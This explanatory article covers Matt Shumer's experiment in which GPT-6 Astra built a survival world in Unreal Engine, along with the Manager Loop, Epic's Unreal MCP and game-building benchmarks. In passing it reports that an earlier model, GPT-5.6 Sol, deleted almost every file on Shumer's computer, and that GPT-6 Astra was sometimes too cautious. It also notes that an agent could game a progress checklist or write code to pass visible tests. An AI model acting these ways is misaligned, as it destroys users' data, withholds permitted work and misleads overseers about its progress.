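# The GPT-6 Astra agent that built a simulated world inside Unreal Engine

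## What happened in the experiment

In September 2026 Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, made public an experiment with GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI had just released. At Shumer's request the model had built a three-dimensional world in Unreal Engine, Epic Games' software for making and running video games. It then drove the characters who lived there, and who had to cooperate to survive. Shumer later put a working computer into this world, and one of the characters sat down at it and programmed a second world with inhabitants of its own. (From here on, the survival world is the outer world and the one on the computer is the inner world.)

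GPT-6 Astra built the outer world in Unreal Engine because Shumer asked for it. The summary of 24 Канал's *GPT-6 Astra створив симуляцію в симуляції*, a Ukrainian news report of 11 September, calls this outer world a game, placing the agent's new world "inside a game on Unreal Engine". That wording is misleading because a reader could easily picture a commercial game such as Fortnite, and none was involved.

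Shumer invests in AI and is the former chief executive of HyperWrite, a company that makes AI writing and browsing assistants. He also reviews new models in a newsletter, Something Big Is Happening. This project was one of the larger ones he set up while trying out GPT-6 Astra for a review.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on Thursday 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and to ChatGPT subscribers a day later, according to 24 Канал. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). Much of the announcement concerns computer use, in which a model works by operating ordinary programs. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes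 a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The scores include credit for partly finished tasks and the times come from simulations, so the gap between the models is more informative than the absolute times. Shumer's experiment used the September model, not GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

### The outer world

According to 24 Канал, Shumer asked for a survival environment where characters had to work together to keep the group alive. This is a big job, though its size depends on what Unreal Engine supplies and what users must build themselves.

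Futurism's *Press Lergevhtiepsappe to Pay Respects*, an article about an earlier AI game demonstration of Shumer's, describes Unreal and its competitor Unity as game engines that can render 3D worlds in real time. The engine draws the scene from the viewer's position dozens of times a second, and between pictures it moves objects and checks for collisions. Nearly every 3D game needs these functions, so many studios license an engine rather than write their own. Someone still has to build the world by laying out the ground, putting bodies on it and writing rules, such as that a character who doesn't eat grows weaker or that a stick and a stone make an axe. A studio's designers and programmers normally do this, but in this experiment a language model did.

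A language model can't build a world in Unreal Engine on its own, because it takes in text and pictures but puts out only text. Another program has to act on that text and send the result back to the model. The model therefore runs in a loop in which it observes, chooses an action, sees the result and continues until the job is done. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. The agent takes each action through a tool call, a structured request that specifies one operation and its details. The software that feeds the model observations, carries out its tool calls and stores its notes is called the harness.

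To add a campfire, for example, the model writes a call that amounts to "place a campfire at these coordinates". The harness passes the call to the Unreal Editor, the program people normally use to build Unreal worlds, and the editor either places the campfire or returns an error. The harness then adds the result to the model's next input, perhaps with a picture of the scene. If the picture shows the campfire floating half a metre above the grass, the model lowers it in its next call.

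Long jobs need a great many of these rounds. A count exists for a different project from the same period, in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. An enthusiast who goes by CozyBlaze had the model play through Portal, Valve's 3D puzzle game, and the run took 3,336 tool calls, or about one every 26 seconds. (Portal *is* an existing commercial game, and there the model only had to play it.)

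In *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, Shumer (2026) describes the arrangement he used for his biggest projects, which he calls the Manager Loop. One agent coordinates and keeps the project moving. Another does the work in a separate session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and brings in sub-agents where it needs them. Among the results, he lists a "simulated civilization", which is very probably the outer world.

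A long build can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, which for GPT-6 Astra is somewhat above a million tokens, according to 24 Канал. The older remedy was to summarize the work so far and continue from the summary, which loses details such as why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental option in Codex that lets the model keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search the earlier stretches. This option is an example of what a harness does besides passing calls along, though it is unclear whether Shumer had it switched on.

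The project still needed a person. Shumer is enthusiastic about the Manager Loop, but he warns that ambitious long runs need a lot of coordination and that progress can level off if the setup isn't careful. It's fair to say that GPT-6 Astra built the outer world, as long as the person who knew how to organise the work is also given credit.

A model working inside a game engine was also less unusual by then than the headlines suggest. Axios mentions a launch video in which GPT-6 Astra made a 3D game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court, and OpenAI's list of things the model could do included a 3D city scene in Unity. OpenAI's *Playco cut manual fixes 50% prototyping games with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a customer story from release day, describes Playco's tool Playbot, which connects models directly to Unity and to another engine, Godot, so that they can edit scenes, play the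 result, find bugs and fix them. With GPT-6 Astra, the company turned one grey box (a rough level made of plain shapes) into three themed prototypes, and it reported half as many manual fixes as with the previous model. This is advertising, so the figure is likely flattering, and even so it implies that people were still fixing things by hand.

The outer world probably dates from before the release. Shumer's review, dated 3 September, already points to a video of the simulated civilization. Shumer also writes that GPT-6 Astra repaired a broken service for him "over the weekend", which suggests he had the model by the last days of August. By 4 September the footage had reached the Russian gaming press, where PlayGround.ru's *Разработчик показал симуляцию выживания на Unreal Engine с автономными ИИ-жителями* reported a survival simulation with autonomous AI inhabitants. The article's headline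 and summary describe only the survival world and don't mention a computer or a second world.

### The characters start to talk

The day after Shumer set the characters going, he heard them talking to each other. According to 24 Канал, they were discussing how to make tools and who should do which job, and nobody had told them to.

In an ordinary video game, a character such as a shopkeeper is scripted. A writer composes a few lines, and a rule in the code determines when each one plays. Shumer's characters were model-driven, which means that their decisions came from calls to a language model. They ran on roughly the same loop that built the world, on a smaller scale. A harness sends the model a description of what a character can perceive at that moment, the model returns something to do or say, and the engine moves the body accordingly. A character could therefore bring up tools without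 a writer having composed a line about them.

GPT-6 Astra both built the world and made the decisions for the people in it. It could do either job without information about its work on the other, because a language model works from its training and the text it receives in a given call. The call that decides what a hungry character does next, for example, need not include anything about how the terrain was made. How much information the two jobs shared in this case depends on the harness.

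Conversation of this kind also costs money, which is unusual for a video game. Each time a character decides what to do, OpenAI charges for the input tokens that describe its situation and the output tokens that contain its decision. If, as a modest hypothetical, each decision used 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it would cost three cents for input and one cent for output at the September prices. Ten characters who each made one decision a minute would cost $576 a day. Most of that would go on telling them where they are and what has happened so far, rather than on anything they say.

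The real bill for the outer world could be much higher or lower than that. The Portal run came to $571.18 at OpenAI's list prices, or about 17 cents per tool call, though CozyBlaze later said a $200 subscription had covered it (OODA Loop reports both figures). At list prices, $571.18 would buy between about 11 million tokens, if all were output, and 57 million, if all were input. This range ignores OpenAI's separate rates for cached text, but it gives the order of magnitude for one agent working for a day. Shumer, who didn't yet know the launch price when he wrote his review, reported that his large experiments "consumed enormous amounts of tokens", and he expected the amount of model use a person can afford to become much more important.

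### The computer and the second world

Shumer's survival game already had characters who could hold a conversation. He then added a computer on which they could run simulations. According to 24 Канал, one of the characters used it to program another digital world with its own inhabitants.

On screen, a castaway who was recently working out how to make tools walks over to a desk and starts writing software. The character can do whatever the model driving it can do, except what the harness withholds, so it didn't need to progress from stone tools to programming. OpenAI sells that model, GPT-6 Astra, for writing code, and the character could presumably have programmed on the first morning if there had been anything to program on. By installing the computer, Shumer supplied the missing tool call, which connected the character to a machine that executes code.

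Unreal Engine ran the outer world on hardware that Shumer owned or rented, and a computer inside that world ran the inner one. Shumer posted the outcome on X and joked that simulation theory, the idea that our universe is a program on somebody's computer, might turn out to be true. He also cautioned that characters who get a computer for running simulations will naturally run one.

The date of this last step is the least certain. The early coverage on 4 September was about the survival world, and 24 Канал reported the whole sequence on 11 September, so the inner world most likely became public between those dates, though Shumer may have had it earlier. 24 Канал was repeating a story from Vozpopuli, a Spanish news site, so its readers were two steps away from Shumer's own posts.

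## What was made public and how reports differ

Almost everything known about the experiment comes from Shumer, who published a review of GPT-6 Astra, several posts on X and some video. The news reports retell these.

The site estimates that the review takes nineteen minutes to read. It covers much more than the experiment, including Shumer's everyday engineering work, the model's use of a web browser and how easy its messages are to understand. In the summary at the top, he mentions the simulated civilization in half a sentence, with a link to a video. In the other half, he reports "substantial progress" on a New York in the style of the Grand Theft Auto games, which was presumably unfinished. His site has separate pages for the Manager Loop and for the experiments he made with it.

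Shumer posted footage of the survival world on X, and later the result with the computer. The startup network eChai Ventures reproduced a long post about the Manager Loop without naming its author. Shumer almost certainly wrote it, since it uses his term and describes the same sort of build. The post explains how to organise agents for a long job, but it doesn't include the instructions that produced this world.

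The material found so far is not enough to check the experiment. It includes no prompts, code or logs, and no figures for how many characters lived in the outer world, how many times Shumer ran the experiment or what it cost. 24 Канал gives none of these numbers, and Shumer's remark about enormous amounts of tokens covers all his large experiments together. He may well have published some of this, most likely on his experiments page or in a code repository, so it would be unfair to accuse him of withholding it.

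The prompts would show how much of the characters' cooperation was instructed. If each character was told something like "talk to the others and divide up the work", then they were just following instructions when they talked about tools. Even small differences in wording can matter. In the post that eChai Ventures reproduced, the author asks for each phase of a build to be done "extremely well" because asking for "perfect" sent the model back into tiny details, though the author admits that this may be reading too much into it. If one word can have that effect, a sentence about cooperation could shape how a whole group of characters behaves.

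A full log would record, in order, what the model received and returned in each call, so a reader could find the moment when the character approached the computer and see what the harness had just told it about the machine. The number of runs also matters, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same starting position can lead to quite different stories. Viewers can't tell from the video whether Shumer ran the world once or picked the best of, say, twenty runs.

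Video can show figures moving and talking in a 3D world, but it can't fill these gaps. A model-driven character can look exactly like a scripted one, and an editor can cut long periods in which the characters did nothing.

There is also a time-lapse, which reportedly comes from a repeat run that Shumer made for filming. The only account of this found so far is a repost, not Shumer's own post. If the account is right, the time-lapse shows the second run rather than the original events, and its characters would have had no memory of the first run unless the harness supplied it.

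A repeat makes it less likely that the first outcome was a fluke. However, Shumer knew by then what outcome to expect, and he could have steered the run toward it by rewording a prompt, moving the computer closer to the characters or restarting whenever the run went nowhere. There is no sign that he did any of this, but a time-lapse wouldn't show it. An independent repeat using published code would be much stronger evidence.

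### How the story changed in the retelling

PlayGround.ru, Dexerto, Indiatimes and 3DNews all carried the story, and 24 Канал based its 11 September report on Vozpopuli's. Anything Shumer said in English was probably translated into Spanish and then Ukrainian before it appeared in 24 Канал, so his quotations there are at best reliable for their general meaning. The report also includes a frame from the simulation credited to "GPT-6 Astra/OpenAI", although Shumer published the footage.

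Vozpopuli's headline may also have caused some confusion. Judging by the article's web address, the headline was that the agent "beat the game" and then built a simulation inside another one. The Spanish phrase, *se pasa el juego*, normally means finishing a video game, so a reader who took it literally would think the agent had won someone else's game and then made its own. People also use the phrase loosely for doing something outstanding, which fits better here, since nobody has reported that the outer world had an ending to reach.

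The reports also differ on who put the characters into the outer world. 24 Канал reports that GPT-6 Astra made the space and Shumer populated it, while PlayGround.ru reports that Shumer told the model to do both. Both could be true if Shumer decided that there should be characters and the model made them, as it did the rest of the world. Whoever wrote the characters' descriptions could have made one a toolmaker and another a cook. A later discussion of who should do which job would then have been partly determined in advance, and so less surprising.

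It is also unclear whether anyone asked the characters to talk. 24 Канал reports that they discussed tools and duties *самостійно*, "on their own", a word that it uses four times in a short article. This could mean that nobody had asked for any speech, or only that the characters picked the subject themselves. Either Shumer or the model, while it was building, must have given them a way to talk, because a character can only take the actions that the harness offers. Shumer heard the conversation the next day, so he presumably hadn't ordered that particular one.

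The nature of the inner world's inhabitants is the hardest detail to establish. 24 Канал calls them *мешканці* ("residents"), which could describe almost anything that moves around in a simulation. For them to be AI agents, the computer in the game would need a connection to a language model that made their decisions. Without one, the character could still have written a program with hundreds of scripted residents, whose rules might be as simple as "walk towards the nearest food". 24 Канал doesn't mention a connection, so scripted residents are the safer assumption.

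24 Канал's account also contains a smaller inconsistency. It describes one character programming the inner world, but a few lines later it describes several characters deciding what to put in it. The same sentence adds that they didn't attempt any tasks that hadn't been agreed. If true, this would be useful to know about a group of agents with a computer, but 24 Канал doesn't attribute it to Shumer or anyone else, and confirming it would require the logs.

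### Shumer's earlier demonstrations

So much rests on Matt Shumer's account that it is reasonable to ask how his earlier claims have held up. *Matt Shumer*, an anonymous profile from Prometheus Root, describes him as someone whose "wins and his failures play out in public". HyperWrite began in 2020 as a browser extension that completed people's sentences. In April 2023, well before agents became fashionable, Shumer presented an assistant that could operate a web browser.

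The worst episode in Matt Shumer's record is Reflection 70B, a language model he announced in September 2024 as the best open model available. Outside testers couldn't reproduce his published benchmark scores, and he apologised for getting ahead of himself. The idea behind the model was reasonable. According to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Matt Shumer*, a collection of notes on his work, the model could flag a possible mistake in its reasoning before giving a final answer. The collection also notes that the leaderboard at the model-sharing site Hugging Face published a separate evaluation of one version. People could test Reflection 70B because they could download it, but nothing comparable has turned up for the outer world.

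In October 2025, Shumer posted 84 seconds of AI-generated footage of a shooter with the caption "AI games are going to be amazing", and people made fun of it. The Futurism article mentioned earlier, *We're Laugh-Crying at This Footage of an AI-Generated Video Game* (Tangermann, 2025), describes subway stations and cars that pop into existence, a sign for the "Sublone" and an enemy whose own grenade blows up in his face. Shumer answered that the clip was "purely a glimpse into what the future of gaming might look like" and obviously not ready for production. He expected AI-powered games to be incredible in five years. PC Gamer's *Tech investor declares 'AI games are going to be amazing,'* objects that a glimpse of the future is by definition not definite.

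That clip is a poor guide to the 2026 experiment because it came from a video generator, which predicted each frame from the ones before. The generator stored no model of the scene, so a car could vanish as soon as the camera turned away. Unreal Engine stores a car's position even when the car is out of view. Both cases do show Shumer's habit of publishing early and explaining later. Tangermann notes that Shumer also claimed to have "built" an engine resembling Unity and Unreal, which at least one user flatly disbelieved, and promised to make something public soon without making clear what it was.

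A third case counts in his favour. In July 2026 he had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, build a first-person shooter that runs in a web browser. Enterprise DNA's *Matt Shumer one-shot a AAA-quality FPS* reports that the model split the work among sub-agents and kept comparing its results with footage of a real game until they matched. Some people accused Shumer of faking it, and he responded by releasing material from the project for others to use. Within three days the repository had 1,547 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 253 forks (copies to work on), according to Enterprise DNA's *Matt Shumer's single-prompt Three.js FPS ("Claude of Duty")*. Stars and forks measure interest, and few of those people will have checked anything. Still, people who fake a project don't usually release material that others could inspect.

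Shumer has released other tools, including gpt-prompt-engineer, which writes candidate prompts for a task and tests them against each other. According to Antoine Buteau, it can log its test cases, settings and rankings so that others can review the experiment. The outer world has no log of this kind.

Shumer also has a financial interest, because he invests in AI and his newsletter carries advertising. A sponsor's offer of free credits appears at the top of the GPT-6 Astra review. The newsletter shares its name with his February 2026 essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, in which he forecast a disorienting two to five years. A story about a character who programs its own world would help promote that forecast. However, Antoine Buteau notes that when Shumer wrote about an assistant that works by email, he disclosed his investment in the company that supplied its inbox.

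In his review, Shumer complains that GPT-6 Astra is slower than he would like and sometimes too cautious. He still prefers Claude for design and some 3D tasks. He writes that he wouldn't call long-running autonomy solved, because the model can get absorbed in details. He also recounts how its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, deleted almost every file on one of his computers, including corporate documents.

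He was restrained about the experiment as well. 24 Канал quotes him as calling it a fairly artificial situation and reports that he urged people not to rush to sensational conclusions. The article places this warning beside his joke about simulation theory but doesn't make clear whether both were in the same post or the warning came later, after people had become excited. In October 2025, the qualifications came only after the mockery.

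Shumer probably did see what he described. Other people had already shown GPT-6 Astra working inside a game engine, and a model sold for programming can write a small simulation. His record gives more reason to suspect exaggeration than invention. The details that only he could have witnessed, such as how little he told the characters, deserve more caution, because the Reflection 70B model existed but didn't perform as he had announced.

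## How an agent builds a world in Unreal Engine

Whatever prompts Shumer wrote, GPT-6 Astra had to produce a project that Unreal Engine can open and run, just as a human developer would. The main part of such a project is the level, a file that records one place, the objects in it and their positions.

In Unreal, an actor is any object placed in the world, including a boulder or a lamp. Every actor has a position, a rotation and a size. Most also have a mesh, a shape built out of triangles. A material covers the mesh and determines how its surface reflects light, so a developer can make dry, wet and mossy rocks from one mesh by changing the material.

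A level with only these parts would be static scenery, so developers add behaviour in C++, a text-based programming language, or in Blueprints, Unreal's visual programming system, where they connect boxes with lines. A box for "a character touches this mushroom" might lead to one for "put it in the character's bag". One feature often combines several kinds of work. A campfire could have its rules in C++, a Blueprint that attaches them to the mesh, and flames made in Niagara, Unreal's effects system.

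The difference between C++ and Blueprints matters more to a language model than to a person. *CraftBench-UE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in Unreal, notes that the engine saves Blueprints as binary files. A model can rewrite a C++ file as it would any other text, but little besides Unreal's own software can interpret a Blueprint file, so the model has to change it through the Unreal Editor.

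The engine also computes a navigation mesh, which maps the surfaces where a character of a given size can walk and leaves out slopes that are too steep and gaps that are too narrow. When a character has to reach the stream, the engine finds a route on the mesh and moves the character along it, so the model controlling the character only has to specify the destination. If the builder places a boulder on a path and the mesh isn't updated, characters may walk straight into it. Characters can also get stuck in doorways, and a screenshot of the village may not show either problem.

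Epic offers MetaHuman, a toolkit for making realistic digital people. A developer shapes a face and a body and gets a character with a skeleton, hair, clothes and a face that can move in speech. The character still needs a script or an AI model to control its behaviour. The toolkit spares the developer one of the hardest modelling jobs, because viewers notice small faults in a human face that they would miss in a tree. It's unclear whether the characters in the outer world are MetaHumans, but if they are, Epic deserves most of the credit for how they look.

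### Three ways to work on the project

The most direct way for an agent to build all this is to write files. It can write the C++ code, as well as short scripts that the editor runs, for example to place 400 pine trees on a hillside. If the trees stand too close together, the agent changes one number and runs the script again. But an agent working this way sees little besides error messages, and a script that plants all 400 trees upside down may not produce any.

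An agent can also operate the editor through the screen, as a person does. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model responds with a mouse click or typing, and the harness sends the next screenshot. OpenAI heavily advertised this method, called computer use, at the release. It works with every button in the editor, including those that scripts can't reach. However, each click requires a call to the model with an image attached, and dragging a log ten centimetres to the left in a 3D view is awkward even for a person using a mouse.

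The third way is for the editor to offer tools to the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this. A program publishes a list of named operations and the inputs each one needs, and any agent that follows the standard can call those operations. The agent doesn't have to find the right menu, and it gets back a structured answer instead of a picture it has to interpret.

These methods combine well. An agent might write the rules as code, place objects with tools and look at the screen when something looks wrong. It is unclear which methods Shumer's agents used. A reasonable guess is that they mixed code and editor tools, since they ran in Codex, which writes and runs code and could also connect to Epic's own MCP server.

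### Epic's Unreal MCP

Epic Games released its server, Unreal MCP, with version 5.8 of the engine. Epic's online documentation as of August 2026, just before the experiment became public, describes how the server worked.

The developer first switches on two plugins: Unreal MCP, which handles the connection, and All Toolsets, which supplies the tools. The server then starts inside the editor and, by default, accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. It doesn't require a password, so Epic warns developers not to open it to other machines.

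Next, the agent needs the server's address. A command in the editor writes the address to a configuration file, in the format that the chosen agent uses. In August the choices were Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code, Gemini and Codex. The developer starts the agent in the folder that holds this file and can test the connection by asking a question such as "What actors do I have selected?"

The tools come in groups called toolsets, including one for actors, one for materials and one for whole scenes. Each tool has a written description and a list of the values it accepts, which the model relies on to work out what the tool does. Epic therefore asks developers to take as much care over the descriptions as over any public programming interface. Most of the basic toolsets are in Python, and developers can add their own. A coding agent could also add tools. For example, it might write one that places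 a campfire with its light, smoke and rules, and then call it thirty times.

Sending the agent descriptions of hundreds of tools would be expensive. If there were 300 tools and each description took 400 tokens, the full list would be 120,000 tokens long and would cost $1.20 at GPT-6 Astra's input price each time the model read it, before any discount for repeated text. By default, Unreal MCP instead gives the agent a few general tools for finding and running the others. In August there were three, which listed the toolsets, described one toolset in detail and ran a tool from it. By November, Epic Games had split the second into two, so there are now four: `list_toolsets`, `describe_toolsets` for an outline, `describe_tools` for the full details of particular tools, and `call_tool`.

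The server runs calls one at a time on the editor's game thread, although the editor can do other work in parallel on other threads. Epic also tells agents not to send overlapping calls. This prevents conflicts, such as one agent moving a hut while another deletes it.

Agents that share one editor through Unreal MCP also have to queue. The post that eChai Ventures reproduced mentions running 96 sub-agents at a time. If all of them had shared one editor, and each call had taken half a second, the last agent in line would have waited about 48 seconds for every action. They could still have written code in parallel, since that doesn't involve the editor. They could also have used several copies of the editor, because the server's address is adjustable, but somebody would then have had to merge the results. Some agents stop waiting for an answer after about two minutes, so Epic's November documentation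 advises splitting long jobs, such as big scripts and test runs, into shorter calls.

In August Epic warned that many features were "incomplete or missing" and that the interface could change at any time. Epic still labeled the plugin Experimental in November, although by then the editor enabled it by default. Epic had also added what it calls agent skills, written instructions that a model can load when it needs them. One of these covers placing actors and when to snap them to the ground, presumably because models had been leaving objects floating.

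A finished game can also run the server without the editor, though in August the game's developer had to register each tool by hand. A model could in principle use this to control characters in a running game, but there is no sign that Shumer did so.

### A campfire that keeps people warm

Suppose the agent has to add a campfire that keeps people warm. We can follow this small request from start to finish, using invented numbers.

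The agent lists the toolsets, reads the description of the actor toolset, and calls a tool that creates an actor from a campfire mesh at given coordinates. The tool returns the new actor's name. At this point the campfire is only a decoration and doesn't keep nearby characters from freezing to death.

The agent gives every character a number called warmth, between 0 and 100, and writes a rule in C++. Once a second, each character within a certain distance of the campfire gains two points, and everyone else loses one. The distance is a setting on the campfire, so the agent can adjust it later without changing the code. The agent enters 5, meaning five metres. The code compiles, the editor reports no errors, and the campfire is in the right place.

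The agent then runs the level inside the editor, using Unreal's Play-in-Editor mode. It puts a test character 1.8 metres from the fire, sets the character's warmth to 50 and waits twenty seconds. If the rule works, the warmth should be 90.

A screenshot shows the character standing beside a strong fire, but the warmth bar in the corner is shorter than before. The agent can't tell why from the image, so it reads the warmth value, which is 30. The character has lost exactly one point a second, so the rule must be treating it as out of range. The agent then checks the distance between the character and the fire, which is 180. Unreal measures in centimetres, so the character would have to stand in the fire to be within the range setting of 5.

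The agent changes the setting to 500, runs the test again and reads 90. A careful agent would also put a second character eight metres away and check that that character still gets colder, because a setting of 50,000 would have passed the first test too but made the fire heat the whole valley.

*CraftBench-UE* distinguishes structural requirements, such as code that compiles and references that point to real files, from behavioural ones, such as a character who slows down while gliding. The faulty campfire met every structural requirement, and the mistake appeared only when the level ran and the agent compared a number with the one it expected.

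OpenAI's *Building games with Astra* (2026) describes this way of working on a real project, though the game runs in a web browser, not Unreal. A developer used Codex to build Void Explorer, a space game with 2,048 star systems and more than 10,000 planets that the player can land on. The game lets test programs read its internal state, such as which planet the ship is approaching and whether the terrain is ready. It also has prepared starting points for orbit, descent and landing, so the model could return to a problem without flying across the universe each time.

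The developer also kept tests that used the real controls, because a scene that starts with the ship on the ground doesn't show that the ship can land. These tests could catch faults that no screenshot would reveal, such as ground that is visible but not yet solid. The model also fixed a fault in which the game kept requesting pieces of terrain during a descent, then changing its selection and discarding them. In a simulated nine-second test, the game discarded 6,074 jobs before the fix and 13 after it.

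A person still directed much of the work. The developer played the game, complained when a planet nearly vanished on approach or the colours jumped, and judged whether the fix felt right. GPT-6 Astra could find out why the planet vanished, but a person had to decide that it was a problem. An AI society in a survival world would need the same human attention, which becomes the bottleneck over a much longer build.

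### The Manager Loop

A campfire takes perhaps a dozen calls, and a survival world needs hundreds of features like it. On a job that long, GPT-6 Astra can slow down, as Shumer warned, and spend its effort on small details.

This can happen because an agent that has just fixed a campfire can always improve it further. The smoke could drift with the wind, the logs could char, and the light could flicker on nearby faces. Each of these would be an improvement, and everything the model has recently read is about the campfire, while the mention of the missing river is thousands of lines further back.

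The Manager Loop counters this by having one agent, the manager, keep the plan while another, the implementer, does the work. The user first discusses the goal with the manager, which writes a very long checklist and divides it into phases. The manager then assigns one phase at a time to the implementer, which works in its own Codex session until that phase is complete and then reports back.

Both agents run in what Codex calls goal mode. According to O'Reilly's *Loop Engineering*, an agent in this mode keeps working until a condition written by the user is true, and a separate small model checks the condition after every turn so that the agent doesn't grade its own work. O'Reilly's example is that every test in a certain folder passes, which leaves little room for judgment. The Manager Loop's condition, that a phase be complete and extremely well done, is far looser, so the checking model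 has to judge the quality of the work.

The idea came from Shumer's own workflow. He used to have the model write the checklist, and then he handed out the phases one by one, until he wondered why a second AI couldn't do that part. Much of the manager's role is therefore to keep the work moving, for example by accepting the campfire and then asking about the river. Running the manager in a separate session probably helps too, because its input contains the plan and the reports and isn't full of compiler errors.

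The post that eChai Ventures reproduced adds a technique that its author calls a hunch. The implementer keeps a simple web page with the whole checklist, ticks off items as it finishes them, and charts the ticked boxes over time. The user can tell it to move on if it hasn't ticked a box for a certain period. The boxes aren't equal, as the author admits, so an agent could look busy by finishing the easy ones. Still, a model can detect a flat line on a chart, whereas it has no built-in way to track that it has spent three hours on smoke.

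Shumer ran many of his bigger experiments at Ultra, a setting that makes the model reason longer before it acts, which takes more time and costs more. The post reports far better results with the Manager Loop than with anything else its author had tried, but it gives no measurements. Nobody appears to have built the same world both with and without a manager.

Researchers have measured similar designs. *Ledger-Based Self-Orchestration* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a team in which a manager assigns tasks to five workers who share a folder of files. A verifier then runs the sample tests that come with the problem. If the solution fails, the team starts another cycle, up to ten. The loop stops early if the manager sets exactly the same task again. The manager can't declare a job finished while the tests still fail.

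The experiment used 100 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming puzzles. These are the scores for four of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Baseline | With manager and workers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 32.2 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 77.0 | 85.0 |

The weakest model gained about 30 percentage points and the strongest gained 8. The strongest had less room to improve, so its smaller gain doesn't show that good models hardly need a manager. Working as a team eliminated roughly a third to two thirds of each model's failures. Some of that improvement must come from repetition, since five workers and ten cycles allow up to fifty attempts at a problem, with test results in between. A fair comparison would give the single model the same number of attempts.

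These puzzles are also much smaller than a survival world, and each comes with tests. Somebody could write equally strict tests for some parts of the outer world, such as the campfire. For other parts, such as whether a forest looks inviting, there is no sample test to run, so the manager's opinion is the only check.

*AutoUE* (2026), a system of several agents that generates 3D games in Unreal Engine, is closer to Shumer's subject. According to *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a benchmark that surveys such systems, AutoUE uses Unreal Editor tools to place assets, writes the gameplay code and automates the playtesting. Playtesting is the step that caught the five-centimetre campfire, and AutoUE builds it into the system, while the Manager Loop, at least as the post describes it, leaves testing to the implementer's judgement. AutoUE came out in March, about half a year before Shumer's world, so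 building a game in Unreal with a team of agents wasn't new in September, and the inhabitants were the more unusual part of his project.

### Other evidence that models can do this

The largest example comes from Epic Games. In December 2021 the company released *The Matrix Awakens*, a demonstration set in a huge, detailed city, and later gave the city away as a sample project called City Sample. Epic had built that city with procedural tools in Houdini, a separate program. For Unreal Engine 5.8 it built a new city entirely inside the engine, with uneven ground, curved roads and forests, and had Anthropic's language model Claude help through Unreal MCP.

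Claude built the city with Unreal's Procedural Content Generation framework (PCG), in which a developer connects rules into a graph and the engine generates the objects. A rule might line a road with buildings of a certain style, or fill a slope with trees and keep them off the paths. This suits a language model well because it can describe a whole forest once, in a rule. Placing 10,000 trees with one tool call each would take well over an hour at half a second per call, and the model would have to invent 10,000 positions. A person can also change the density of the trees afterwards without starting again.

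Epic's staff had prepared a lot for Claude, including components for roads, buildings, forests and parks, and grammars that define how a façade fits together. The city is therefore good evidence that a model can assemble a large place from parts that experts made, but weaker evidence that it could make the parts. Epic, which sells the engine, gives no figures for the time, the cost or the number of corrections. If Shumer's agents used PCG, or bought their trees and huts from a library as many developers do, a large and handsome outer world would be less impressive than it looks.

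Creative Bloq reports that OpenAI showed GPT-6 Astra modelling a house in Blender, a free 3D modelling program, and then turning it into a scene in Unreal Engine 5 that a visitor can walk through. The purpose was to let designers and clients explore a building before anyone builds it. The transfer takes some care, because a house that looks right in Blender can arrive in Unreal at the wrong size or with doorways that block the visitor. OpenAI chose this example to advertise the model, and one house with no occupants is a smaller job than a settlement. The demonstration does confirm that the model could make its own building and get it working in the engine that Shumer used.

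The Playco figure from the first section, half as many manual fixes, is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting number, at least in its headline results. A drop from forty fixes to twenty and a drop from four to two would both be 50%, but they would describe very different tools. The remark that most of the three prototypes worked on the first take is more informative. However, all three started from the same grey box, so the model already had a layout that worked as a game.

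A demonstration shows what a model managed at least once. Benchmarks test several models on the same tasks and check the results by fixed rules. Researchers published a number of benchmarks for game building in 2026. *GameDevBench* (February 2026) suggests that hardly anyone had studied agents working in a game engine because the idea "seemed inconceivable until recently".

*GameDevBench* takes its tasks from tutorials for Godot, a free engine whose projects consist of text, apart from images and similar assets, so an ordinary coding agent can work on them without special tools. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) also uses Godot but asks for a complete game, with scenes, scripts, controls and a user interface, and the game has to start. It rejects Unreal and other commercial engines because they are heavier to install, have restrictive licences, use binary files and depend on an editor. These make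 testing harder, and most of them also make building harder for an agent. A survival world of the same complexity would probably have been easier for GPT-6 Astra to build in Godot or in a browser.

*GameEngineBench* (2026) tests agents in Unreal on tasks drawn from public projects. It checks their work with hidden tests, so an agent can't read the tests and write code just to pass them. Language models helped write the tests but played no part in grading. Experts reviewed 195 graded submissions and agreed with every verdict, which is reassuring because a strict automatic test can easily reject a good solution that its writer hadn't thought of.

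These three benchmarks came out before GPT-6 Astra, so their original results don't cover it. *CraftBench-UE* followed in September and tests seven models on 70 Unreal tasks. 33 tasks require C++, 25 require Blueprints or other native Unreal files, and 12 require editor scripts. Ten pairs of tasks ask for the same gameplay feature once in C++ and once as a Blueprint. If a model succeeds in C++ but fails in the Blueprint, the difficulty is with the format rather than the feature. The benchmark also compares two sets of MCP tools with a baseline in which the agent has only files and a command line, which directly measures how much an agent gains from editor tools.

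The tasks are small, however. One editor script has to create and save a level with six named objects. A model could do very well on such tasks and still be unable to build a world where food, weather, tools and tired characters all affect each other, because many of the faults in such a world only appear when its parts interact. For example, a campfire and rain might each work separately, but the fire might keep burning in a downpour.

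*UnityBench-Mini3D*, which appeared in October and uses the Unity engine, comes closer to this. Each task has a series of human-written milestones, which the benchmark checks while the game runs, so a half-finished game earns partial credit. The same method would work for a survival world. One milestone could be that a cold character recovers by the fire, the next that rain puts the fire out, and a later one that two characters can carry a log too heavy for one. Shumer's checklist was already similar, except that the implementer marked its own work as done.

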